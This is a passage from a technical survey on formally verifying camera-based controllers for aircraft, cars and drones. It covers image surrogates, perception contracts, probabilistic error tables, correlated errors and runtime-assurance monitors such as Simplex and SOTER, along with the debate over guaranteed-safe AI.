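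It connects to the trained controller to form a single network that takes the aircraft's position and outputs a command. The researchers divided the possible positions into 4,096 regions and calculated how much the command could vary within each region without breaking the requirement. They then used a standard verifier to check that the command stays within that limit. The checks whose times they report took 76 seconds on average, and at that rate all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. The requirement was only that the aircraft keep out of one unsafe region during 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, which is much weaker than requiring it to land safely.

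This camera model is exact for a world that consists of two lines. A real runway also has painted numbers, tyre marks and shadows, and a real camera adds noise, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry name as a limitation. The network also grows with the image size, and at 224 × 224 pixels the same construction would need 6.8 million ReLUs.

### Objects as moving cut-outs

Some scenes are too detailed to draw with lines but still move in simple ways. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut the picture into objects and let each one shift or rotate separately. A mask records what fraction α of each pixel an object covers, and the pixel's colour is then

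α · object + (1 − α) · background.

If a black pole covers half of a pixel whose background has a brightness of 200, the pixel's brightness is 100. As the pole turns, the covered fraction α changes, and the method bounds every pixel from above and below with linear functions of the pole's angle. It then blends the objects and passes the result through the controller and the equations of motion.

The researchers tested this on three standard exercises, in which a network balances a pole on a cart, controls a pendulum or swings an arm with two joints. With colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the possible images at one step took 4 to 26 seconds. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps and then widened, most visibly for the second half of the arm. The arm's bounds were also looser at the highest resolution, but each resolution had its own controller, so the number of pixels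 may not be the cause.

These scenes suit the method because they are flat. When a drone moves sideways past a bridge, a near girder shifts further in the image than a distant one, and a hidden face of the near girder comes into view. Shifting or rotating a cut-out can't produce that face, so a drone's camera model needs the scene in three dimensions.

### Rendering a reconstructed scene

Engineers can obtain such a model from photographs. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and opacities until the rendered pictures match the photographs. To render a view from a new position, it projects each blob onto the image, sorts the blobs by distance and blends their colours. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) carries out this calculation for a whole range of camera positions at once. It computes a lowest and a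 highest colour for every pixel, and no position in the range can produce a colour outside these bounds.

Sorting is one of the difficult steps, because a moving camera can change which blob is in front. In an example from Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, a second paper with the same main title, two white blobs with opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 overlap in one pixel. Against a black background, the brightness is 0.9 whichever is in front:

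0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

A tool that does not know the order might assume only that each blob in the sorted list has an opacity between 0.5 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white. The researchers instead compare the blobs in pairs. Let q be 1 if the fainter blob is in front and 0 if it is behind. The brightness is

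0.8 · (1 − 0.5q) + 0.5 · (1 − 0.8(1 − q)) = 0.9,

because the terms with q cancel. As with the drone's state and action in the previous section, the bound is tight only if the tool remembers that two quantities depend on the same thing.

The bounds are still loose for real scenes. In one test, Li and colleagues used an airport scene made of almost 900,000 blobs and let the camera rotate by up to 0.06 degrees either way. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour was 0.40, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart, while images sampled from the same range of rotations differed by only 0.02. The usual remedy is to divide the range into smaller pieces and render each one separately.

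Ji and colleagues used this method to verify perception networks on blob scenes and on neural radiance fields, in which a network stores the scene. In one test, a camera circles an aeroplane at a distance of 40 metres. They divided the circle into 62,832 pieces, each about 4 millimetres long, and tried to prove that a standard classifier recognises the aeroplane from every position in each piece. They succeeded for 74.5% of the pieces, in 19 hours. They found no error in samples from 96.0% of the pieces, so for about a fifth of the circle the classifier seems to be right but they could not prove it. For a truck, they proved 31.9% of the pieces and found no error in samples from 71.8%.

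Their most drone-like test used a network that estimates the camera's position relative to an object. They built it on GateNet, a design for finding the gates in drone races, and retrained it on the aeroplane and the truck. The verifier had to prove that the network's error was at most 20%. It did so for 70.0% of the segments of a straight camera path in the best case and 22.2% in the worst.

Each of these proofs covers one image at a time, so it shows that the estimate is good at a given position but not where a drone would go if it acted on a series of estimates. The camera positions also lie along a single line or circle, whereas a drone can move in three directions and turn about three axes. As Ji and colleagues point out, the analysis also assumes that the reconstruction matches reality. The reconstruction would omit a wire too thin to appear in the photographs, or a scaffold put up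 after they were taken.

### Networks that generate the images

Another kind of surrogate is a neural network with no explicit geometry. Researchers train it on many pairs of states and images until it can produce a plausible image for any state. Verifiers can already handle its operations, so researchers can connect it directly to the perception network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the two test problems that most of this work has focused on.

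Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced the first in 2022. An aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A camera on the wing takes pictures, which the system shrinks to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network uses them to estimate the aircraft's state (its sideways position and heading), and a fixed rule sets the steering. The team replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from the training images. The generator receives the state and two further numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state.

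The training images came from X-Plane, a flight simulator. The team then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the original was too hard to verify, and checked the closed loop on a grid of 128 × 128 cells of starting states. The verifier was thus analysing an imitation of a generator of simulated photographs. (The same taxiing problem reappears later with a probabilistic analysis.)

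In 2025, Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak added the second problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. They analysed several steps of the loop as a single calculation to limit the growth of the bounds, but still could not settle 38% of the starting states.

Part of the difficulty is that the two latents, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell whether that range includes dusk or a wet runway. If the range is too narrow, the proof does not cover some images that the camera will record. If it is too wide, the proof must also cover images that no camera would record, which loosens the bounds.

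Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latents in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their network, a deterministic world model, generates exactly one 96 × 96 pixel image for each state. They train it to match the real image, with extra weight on the parts that influence the controller, and to make the controller respond as it would to the real image. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the second training aim reduced the average error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018. Across four small tasks, none involving a drone, the final bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

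Even so, the vision part of the loop caused most of the remaining imprecision, 67% to 78% on average. CLIPPER showed the reverse for controllers that are given their state directly, where the physics caused most of the imprecision. In the two tasks with four uncertain quantities, after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, the method left 8% of the starting states undecided for a cart with a pole and 56% for a braking car. The proofs covered 20 control steps.

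A model that produces one image per state cannot represent a cloud passing in front of the sun. Training on the controller's responses also fits the surrogate to one particular controller. When Geng and colleagues gave those responses much more weight in training, the images became up to eleven times less accurate, while the controller's actions stayed about as accurate as before. If engineers retrain the controller, they may need a new surrogate.

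### The braking test in full

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but give each one a physical meaning. Their colour version of the braking problem has only one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon. The first layer of the surrogate turns the state into a coarse picture of 4 × 4 cells, and three more stages each double its width and height, bringing it to 32 × 32 pixels. The sun's height then rescales and shifts the colours, so it changes only the appearance of the scene and not the geometry, which the state fixes. The network has fewer than 29,000 weights, and training it on images from 150 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, took about 30 seconds.

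The state is the car's distance to the obstacle (up to 60 metres) and its speed (up to 30 metres per second). A perception network estimates the distance from each image. The controller combines this estimate with the true speed and sets the brakes 20 times a second. A 100 × 100 grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For each cell, the car must stop before reaching the obstacle from every state in the cell and for every image the surrogate can produce.

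The procedure starts with the method that needs the least computation, simulating 5,000 drives from each cell. If any drive ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe. For the other cells, the procedure computes reachable sets forwards, splits cells where the bounds are too loose, and finally works backwards from the collision, as FABRIC does.

| | Cai, Fan and Bak, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues, colour |
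|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | GAN | The same GAN | World model |
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Collision found | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

On the greyscale problem, the new procedure settled every cell. Nearly all of the 1,043 hours went into the cells that the earlier method had left open, at an average of about 16 minutes each. The cells that the earlier method had proved safe took less than ten hours altogether. Working backwards supplied more than half of the proofs (3,774 of 6,536). On the colour problem, the procedure settled over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. Almost all of the undecided cells were ones it had not yet started on, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

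Most of the thousands of collisions were physically unavoidable, so they do not show that the controller is poor. With the brakes fully on, the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v it needs at least v²/(2 × 7.93) metres to stop, which is 57 metres at 30 metres per second. In nearly a third of the starting region, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance and no controller could avoid it. The search found collisions in about 35% of the cells, only slightly more than that unavoidable share.

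An important weakness of the complete greyscale result is also that it uses the older GAN, whose images match the scene poorly. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the GAN scored 0.449 against simulated frames. A greyscale world model scored 0.713, but the researchers did not run the verification with it. The colour world model scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a colour GAN with over 100 times as many weights. That comparison somewhat favours the world model, which received the sun's true height for each frame while the GAN did not. Still, it suggests that a more faithful surrogate need not be harder to verify, at least for a scene with one obstacle and one kind of variation. The colour GAN's verification problem was too large for the graphics processor's memory.

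The choice of perception network matters too. The colour benchmark originally came with one that uses attention, the source of the hard-to-bound products in the vision transformers described earlier. The researchers replaced it with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and then compared three networks with a budget of ten GPU-hours each:

| Perception network | Weights | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
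|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

At the original size, each proof for this network took about an hour, compared with five minutes for the convolutional network, but this network estimated distances more than twice as accurately. An engineer who wants the faster proofs has to accept less accurate distance estimates, even though the proofs are meant to improve safety.

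### What a drone would add

The car drives straight at the obstacle, its camera never tilts, and it stays safe once it has stopped. A quadcopter flying between girders, by contrast, tilts in order to move, so every correction changes the camera image. Gusts push it in directions that the controller did not command. It also has to keep flying, so a proof that covers twelve seconds does not show that it is safe after that.

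The number of state variables is the largest obstacle. The image from a drone's camera depends on at least six, three for position and three for rotation. With 100 intervals for each, as in the braking test, the grid would have a trillion cells. The greyscale test took about six minutes per cell on average, and at that rate verifying the whole grid would take some 12 million years on one graphics processor. Ten intervals per variable would give a million cells, which would take 100 processors about six weeks. But each cell would be ten times as wide in every direction, and the bounds for the wider range of images it covered would probably be too loose to prove anything. Neither estimate includes the drone's speeds or its rates of rotation.

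The surroundings multiply the verification work further. The sun's height is a single number, but a bridge inspection also involves cloud, rain on the lens, reflections from water, moving traffic and the layout of the bridge. A 32 × 32 pixel image can show a car ahead but is too coarse to show a cable.

### From the surrogate to the real camera

Every proof so far shows that the system is safe for all starting states in a set and all images the surrogate can generate. To apply such a proof to a real vehicle, we would need to know that the surrogate can generate the real camera's images, or images close enough to them that the difference cannot affect safety. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and Geng and colleagues say the same about theirs.

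A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the height controller corrects half of the estimated error at each step, and in the surrogate the estimate is always exact. The proof then shows that the error x shrinks to zero. On the real drone, a low sun shifts every estimate by 0.4 metres, so the controller computes

x′ = x − 0.5(x + 0.4) = 0.5x − 0.2.

The drone settles where x′ = x, at x = −0.4, or 40 centimetres too low. It would crash into a beam 30 centimetres below the intended path, even though every step of the proof was correct.

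A robustness proof cannot close the gap by showing that the perception network gives the same answer for the surrogate's image and the real one, because the two images differ too much. The colour world model's typical error is 0.118 of the brightness range, or about 30 levels out of 255, whereas the robustness proofs described earlier allowed changes of 1 to 8 levels. The researchers trained and tested the model on simulated frames, so this error does not include the further difference between the simulator and a real road.

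Average error is a weak guide to a surrogate's quality. If lens flare appears in one frame out of a thousand, a surrogate that never shows it can still have an excellent average, but that frame may be the one that causes the network to make an error. Geometric models and reconstructed scenes avoid some of the errors of image generators because their objects move as solid objects do, though they are no better at reproducing effects that their builders left out.

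Counterexamples suffer much less from this problem. If the search finds a collision in the surrogate, it gives a specific starting state and sun height, which engineers can reproduce in the simulator or on a test track. If the real car stops in time, the counterexample was false, and checking it took little time. A false proof of safety gives them no specific case to test. For now, a perception surrogate may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

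### The dispute over world models

The same gap is central to a wider argument about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers should establish the safety of powerful AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex and the braking study, is a co-author. In the braking study, which is a small-scale version of the proposal, the world model consists of the car's equations of motion and the image generator, and the specification is that the distance never reaches zero.

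Andrew Dickson disagreed the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but a physical system only roughly follows any symbolic description, so the most we can expect is a guarantee about an approximation over a short time. He also doubted that anyone could collect enough detailed data about complicated surroundings. Anyone can recheck a proof about software on their own computer, but a proof about a physical machine is of little use to people who have not inspected the machine, since damage such as a chipped propeller makes a drone different from the one the proof describes.

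Defenders of the proposal, including co-author Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply to critics, answer that it never offered certainty about the physical world. A world model can give a range of outcomes or probabilities instead of a single exact prediction, and the result can be an upper limit on the chance of harm.

The proof of the height limit supports this answer. It uses a deceleration b that the drone can always achieve rather than an exact description of the propellers and the air. As long as the real deceleration is at least b and the other bounds hold, the theorem applies to the real drone, even if the model is crude in other respects. Dickson's point about inspection still stands, but engineers can deal with it by measuring the drone's braking, subtracting a generous margin and checking the value again before each flight.

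Nobody has yet found an equivalent of b for cameras, which would be a set of images certain to include whatever the camera will record but small enough for a verifier to prove something useful. The surrogates in the braking test do not provide such a set, because a real frame almost never matches any image they can generate. Dickson's objection therefore applies fully to today's proofs about cameras, although it is much weaker against proofs about motion. More realistic generators would bring the images closer to real frames but would not supply the missing bound. A bound may be easier to find for the perception network's output, a distance or position whose error engineers can measure in metres.

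## Replacing the perception network with a measured error bound

Even when nobody can describe the images a camera will record, engineers can often work out how accurate the estimates made from them must be. Suppose the height controller has to keep a drone within 0.3 metres of its intended path, because there are beams above and below. Let x be the drone's true height error and y the network's estimate of it. The controller corrects half of the estimated error, so the next error is x − 0.5y, and the drone stays between the beams if

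2x − 0.6 ≤ y ≤ 2x + 0.6.

At x = 0, any estimate from −0.6 to 0.6 metres is safe. At x = 0.3, right under the upper beam, the safe range is 0 to 1.2, so the network may overestimate the drone's height by up to 0.9 metres but must not place the drone below the path. If every estimate satisfies the condition, a drone that starts between the beams remains between them at every later control step, by the same induction as for the 120-metre limit. The proof does not involve images. The low sun in the previous section, which added 0.4 metres to every estimate, breaks the condition only in the lowest 10 centimetres of the drone's range.

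### Conformance and correctness

A condition like this is called a perception contract. It is a relation M between the true state s and the estimate, and M(s) stands for the set of estimates it permits in state s. With P for the camera, N for the perception network and w for the surroundings, the safety argument has two parts:

conformance: N(P(s, w)) is in M(s), for every state s and all surroundings w in a stated range;

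correctness: the drone meets its safety requirement whenever every estimate is in M(s).

This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that one part of a system works if another part meets a stated condition, then check that condition separately.

With an error bound in place of the perception network, correctness depends only on the controller and the drone's motion, so the tools for drones with a known state can prove it once they allow for an uncertain estimate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes whether a controller stays safe under the worst possible sequence of estimation errors and outside disturbances. Other researchers design the controller around the error bound. With *VISION-SLS* (2026), a simulated race car that senses its surroundings by laser stayed safe in every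 trial, compared with 93% of trials for an earlier method. These guarantees hold only if the error bound is valid.

A network verifier cannot prove conformance, because it only bounds the network's output over a set of images. The contract compares that output with the drone's true height, which is not an input to the network. Mitra and colleagues make this point when they distinguish perception contracts from input-output contracts for networks. However fast the verifier, relating the images to the true height would require the missing camera function P.

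Engineers therefore measure conformance by running the perception software on images whose true state they know, from a simulator or from flights with extra instruments, and counting how often the estimate is in M(s). They need only the software's inputs and outputs, so the method also works for a sealed module or a mixture of networks and ordinary code.

### Building a contract from data

One way to build a contract is to start from the safety requirement, as in the beam example. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) did this for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They used data to find the typical estimate in each region, then made the permitted set around it as large as safety allowed. This guaranteed correctness as long as the real network's estimates stayed inside the set. In some conditions they did so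 more than 90% of the time, but in parts of the state space the match was poor.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) derives the error bound from data. Its algorithm samples many states and conditions, runs the perception software on each, and fits a curve that predicts the typical estimate for every state. It then fits a radius around that curve large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. The radius can vary with the state, so the bound can be tighter where perception is more accurate.

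A contract built this way may be too loose to prove safety. The algorithm computes the reachable set under the contract and checks whether it stays inside the permitted region. If it does, the proof is complete. If the set is entirely outside the region at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If the set is only partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states, discards the conditions with the worst estimates, and fits a new contract to the remaining data. It always keeps one nominal condition in which the system is known to work.

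The conditions that remain are a candidate for the operational design domain, the range of light, weather, speed and so on in which a system is meant to work. Engineers usually choose this range by judgement, so a method that derives it from the safety requirement is useful. However, the drone then has to recognise when it is outside the range, so it needs some way to measure the light or the fog.

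### A landing aircraft and a racing drone

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated aircraft, using perception software that they considered far beyond what network verifiers could handle. The first aircraft lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres. It has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the approach. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. The second is a quadrotor that flies through a sequence of gates. Its perception software maintains many estimates of its position and gives more weight to those that match the camera image.

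| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Estimates within the bound, when building the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the bound, in test flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Test flights that met the requirement, inside the approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Test flights that broke it, outside those conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

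The last row suggests that the algorithm did not discard conditions needlessly. For the landing aircraft, it also found a problem an engineer might have missed. At normal brightness, a sun angle of about 0.25 to 0.4 radians caused enough glare to hide the runway points, but in dimmer light the same angle helped. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample instead of a proof, and all 30 simulated landings from those positions violated the requirement.

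The correctness proof assumes that every estimate is within the bound, but in the 30 successful landings about 410 of 30,000 estimates, or roughly 14 per landing, were outside it. A typical landing therefore did not satisfy the proof's assumption. One landing even left the computed reachable set, though it still met the requirement. The landings probably succeeded anyway because a single bad estimate hardly moves the aircraft before the next one corrects it. This is reassuring, but it was observed in 30 simulations and the theorem does not establish it. For the racing drone, the researchers aimed for only 70% conformance because its perception was so sensitive, and its starting positions varied by just 0.02 units in each direction.

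The measured percentages also depend on how the samples were chosen. Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee makes sense only if the deployed system encounters the same distribution of states and conditions. The simulations varied two conditions for each aircraft, so the contracts don't cover a wet runway or a dirty lens.

### Drones in formation

The bound can be enlarged until it contains every sample, but correctness may then fail. Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022) show this conflict in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*. Each drone in their simulated formation photographs the ground, matches points in its picture with points in its neighbour's, and calculates the two drones' relative position. The calculation uses ordinary geometry instead of a neural network, but it depends on light and weather in ways that are just as hard to specify.

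The team sampled 10,000 relative positions with the drones 2 to 20 metres apart. The errors grew with distance, and became much worse beyond about 15 metres, where the two pictures overlap too little to supply the eight matching points that the calculation needs. The contract therefore limits the error as a proportion of the distance. If r is the true distance, the estimate must lie between

r/√a and r · √a

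for some number a greater than 1. With a = 1.21, for example, an estimate of a 10-metre gap must lie between about 9.1 and 11 metres.

The controller rounds every distance to the nearest power of *a*, measured on a logarithmic scale. Any estimate that satisfies the contract rounds to the correct value, so the error doesn't affect the drone. Hsieh and colleagues proved that the drones then reach the desired formation from suitable starting positions and never come too close or drift too far apart. The proof assumes that the drones exchange images instantly and always move exactly to one of the rounded positions.

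A larger a permits larger errors but makes the rounding coarser. If the distance must stay between 2 and 20 metres and fog requires a = 16, the possible rounded distances are 1, 16, 256 and so on. The limits of 2 and 20 round to 1 and 16, with no value between them, so the safety theorem covers no starting arrangement. In the simulations, the required a grew faster than exponentially as the fog thickened, and no guarantee was possible in heavy fog.

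The researchers therefore chose bounds that cover 99% or 90% of the samples. At ten estimates a second, a 99% bound would fail about once every ten seconds on average, and the theorem does not cover the drone's behavior after a failure.

### Using the bound in flight

A drone cannot check whether its contract holds, because M(s) depends on the true state and the drone has only the estimate. It can instead use the contract to find which true states could have produced that estimate. If a height estimate of 0.2 metres may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the true height is between −0.1 and 0.5 metres, and a cautious controller prepares for the most dangerous value in that range.

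Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned such a set of possible states for the vision software of a real quadcopter. A controller using this set landed the quadcopter safely on its pad, while one that used the estimates directly failed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the idea to simulated cars following another vehicle in rain and fog. The correction made 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not always contain the true state, which is again a failure of conformance.

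### Turning an error table into probabilities

A contract is the same whether an error happens in half of all frames or in one in a thousand. Another approach is to count how often each error occurs and use those frequencies to calculate the probability of an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for the taxiing problem, which other researchers had tackled with an image generator. They used an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line.

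The team divided the heading into three classes and compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each number by its row total gives a probability. For example, when the aircraft heads straight, the network recognises this with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. A similar table covers the distance from the centre line. These probabilities replace the camera and the network. Together with simple rules for steering and motion, they form a Markov chain, a model that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. The program PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees.

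We can follow the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. According to the published probabilities, the chance that wrong estimates make it turn right is 0.266. At the next step, the chance that it turns right again instead of correcting itself is 0.037. In this coarse model, a second right turn exceeds the 35-degree limit, so the probability of failure within two steps is already about

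0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01.

The team also added a guard that looks for patterns inside the network associated with large errors. It accepts 82.1% of the images. When it rejects one, the system takes another picture, up to ten times before giving up. With the error table for accepted images, the same two-step calculation gives about 0.004. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps because the model's size depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network.

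This method is simple, but its result is only as good as the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. They also tried to account for the limited number of images by calculating a range for the final probability, but within two hours they could not extend that analysis beyond a horizon of four steps. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a related method that uses neither probabilities nor an error table, and derives which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Mitra and colleagues note that developers can use the result as a requirement for a network they have yet to train.

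### Ranges instead of single numbers

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how misleading single probabilities can be. They studied a simulated car that brakes when the object detector YOLO11 recognises an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into intervals and estimated the chance of detection in each as a range, rather than a single number, to allow for the limited data.

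They also widened each range, because the detection rate can vary within a distance interval. If the detector succeeds 90% of the time at 10 metres but only 70% at 15 metres, its average over that interval may be 80%, which is too optimistic for a car at 15 metres even if the average is measured perfectly. A fitted curve determines how much to widen each range, and the guarantee assumes that this curve does not underestimate the variation.

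In 500 test drives that started at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from the obstacle, the car crashed 330 times. The predictions of the model with widened ranges always included the measured probability of a safe stop, while those of the model with single estimates never did, whatever intervals were chosen.

Each of these tables describes one set of conditions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a check for new surroundings. They build a model with ranges, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and compute a lower limit on the probability of safety. They then use data from the new surroundings to estimate the probability that the errors there still fit within the model's ranges. The final guarantee is that the old model still applies with a certain confidence and that, if it does, the system is safe with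 at least a certain probability.

In a synthetic task, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could sense only with noise. Under the model, the agent's chance of success was at least 58%, while in the original surroundings it succeeded every time. On four new datasets from those surroundings, the confidence that the model applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten altered surroundings, where the agent succeeded at most half the time, the confidence was zero. The separation is clear, but the researchers left out milder changes that they could not conclusively label as inside or outside the model.

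Two details limit the guarantee's value for a drone. The reported confidence is the median over all states, so it can be high even if the errors in nearly half of the states no longer fit, and those might be the states closest to an obstacle. The computed safety also depends heavily on how finely the model divides space. In one version of the task, halving the cell width raised the lower limit from 3.6% to 99.98%, although the system had not changed. Finer cells make the model larger, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as their main limitation. Their only vision-based test was a car on a hill with two state variables.

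### When errors come in runs

The Markov models above draw a new error at every step, regardless of whether the previous estimate was wrong. Suppose a drone leaves its corridor after three wrong estimates in a row, and each estimate is wrong with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, the probability that a given three consecutive estimates are all wrong is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

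or one in a million. But frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and glare that spoils one will usually spoil the next. If a wrong estimate is followed by another with probability 0.9, the figure becomes

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081,

which is 8,100 times as high. At 30 estimates a second, the drone with independent errors would leave its corridor about once in nine hours of flight. The drone with repeating errors would leave it about every 41 seconds. Both networks are wrong in 1% of frames, so an error table compiled from shuffled images would be identical for the two.

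Simulated driving confirms that the timing of errors matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle that it sometimes failed to detect. Raising the average detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in cars, accordingly treats sequences of errors as the hazard and notes that rain or snow can link successive errors.

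The taxiing guard has the same problem. If each picture fails the check independently with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about three in 100 million, but sun shining into the lens may make all ten fail.

A shared cause can also link errors within a single image. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examines a system that reads several facts from an image and treats their errors as independent. When one disturbance corrupted several facts together, the system's set of possible states grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. The false assumption made the system too cautious, whereas a system that commits to a single estimate would be more likely to act on a wrong one.

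Engineers can account for repeated errors in a Markov model by including in its state whether the last estimate was wrong. In the example, the model would then use an error probability of 0.9 instead of 0.01 after an error. Engineers need unbroken recordings of whole flights to measure that probability. A recording with a single long stretch of glare provides little information about how often glare occurs, even if it has thousands of frames.

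When a contract holds for only 99% of estimates, the exceptions may cluster. About 14 estimates per landing fell outside the bound and did no harm among roughly a thousand others, but 14 in a row just above the runway could. A contract that always holds avoids this problem because its correctness proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every step.

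## Guarding an unverified network with a verified component

A perception error bound that holds for 99% of estimates leaves a drone unprotected in the other 1%. Runtime assurance assumes that the network will sometimes be wrong. The unverified controller flies the drone, a monitor checks the drone's state many times a second, and a simple backup controller takes over when danger is near. Engineers verify only the monitor and the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority: the network provides the flying skill, but its commands take effect only while the monitor allows them.

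Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second. The backup can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, but up to 0.2 seconds may pass before braking begins. The drone covers 2 metres in that time and then needs

10²/(2 × 5) = 10

metres to stop, so the backup has to step in at least 12 metres from the wall. Further away, the network may issue any command, however foolish.

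### The switching rule and its proof

Most of these designs descend from a control architecture called Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on military jets is a related design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. ASTM International, a standards body, published a practice for such designs, F3269, in 2017 and a newer edition in 2021. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) presents runtime assurance as a way to include functions too complex for traditional approval.

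Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give a full proof for drone software. Let S be a set of states that the backup never leaves once it is in control. In the wall example, S contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance. The monitor runs every Δ seconds and leaves the network in control only if

Reach(s, 2Δ) ⊆ S,

where Reach(s, 2Δ) contains every state the drone could enter from its current state s within two periods, under any commands at all. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, the drone could get 2 metres closer in two periods, and the rule gives the same 12 metres as before.

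The look-ahead covers two periods because the monitor might not detect a problem until its next check, one period later, and the backup may need up to another period to act. While the network is in control, the last successful check guarantees that the drone stays in S for two periods after that check. If the next check fails, one of those periods is left, and the backup takes over within it. The backup then keeps the drone in S. The monitor returns control to the network once the drone is far enough inside S that no commands could take it out within two periods, and the same argument applies again.

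The proof depends only on the range of commands the network can issue, not on how the network works, so it also covers a module whose weights are unavailable. However, the monitor has to be cautious, because it must allow for the worst commands in that range even if the network would never issue them. A slower monitor has to intervene earlier. With Δ = 0.5 seconds, the backup would take control 20 metres from the wall instead of 12.

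### SOTER's drones

Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated surveillance drone that patrols a city, and flew the software on a real 3DR Iris quadcopter. The untrusted controller came with the PX4 autopilot. It was tuned for speed and sometimes overshot into obstacles. On one circuit, the drone took 10 seconds with this controller alone, 14 seconds with the guard and 24 seconds with only the backup. A second guard landed the drone whenever the battery charge, minus the most the drone could use in two periods, was too low for a landing from its maximum height.

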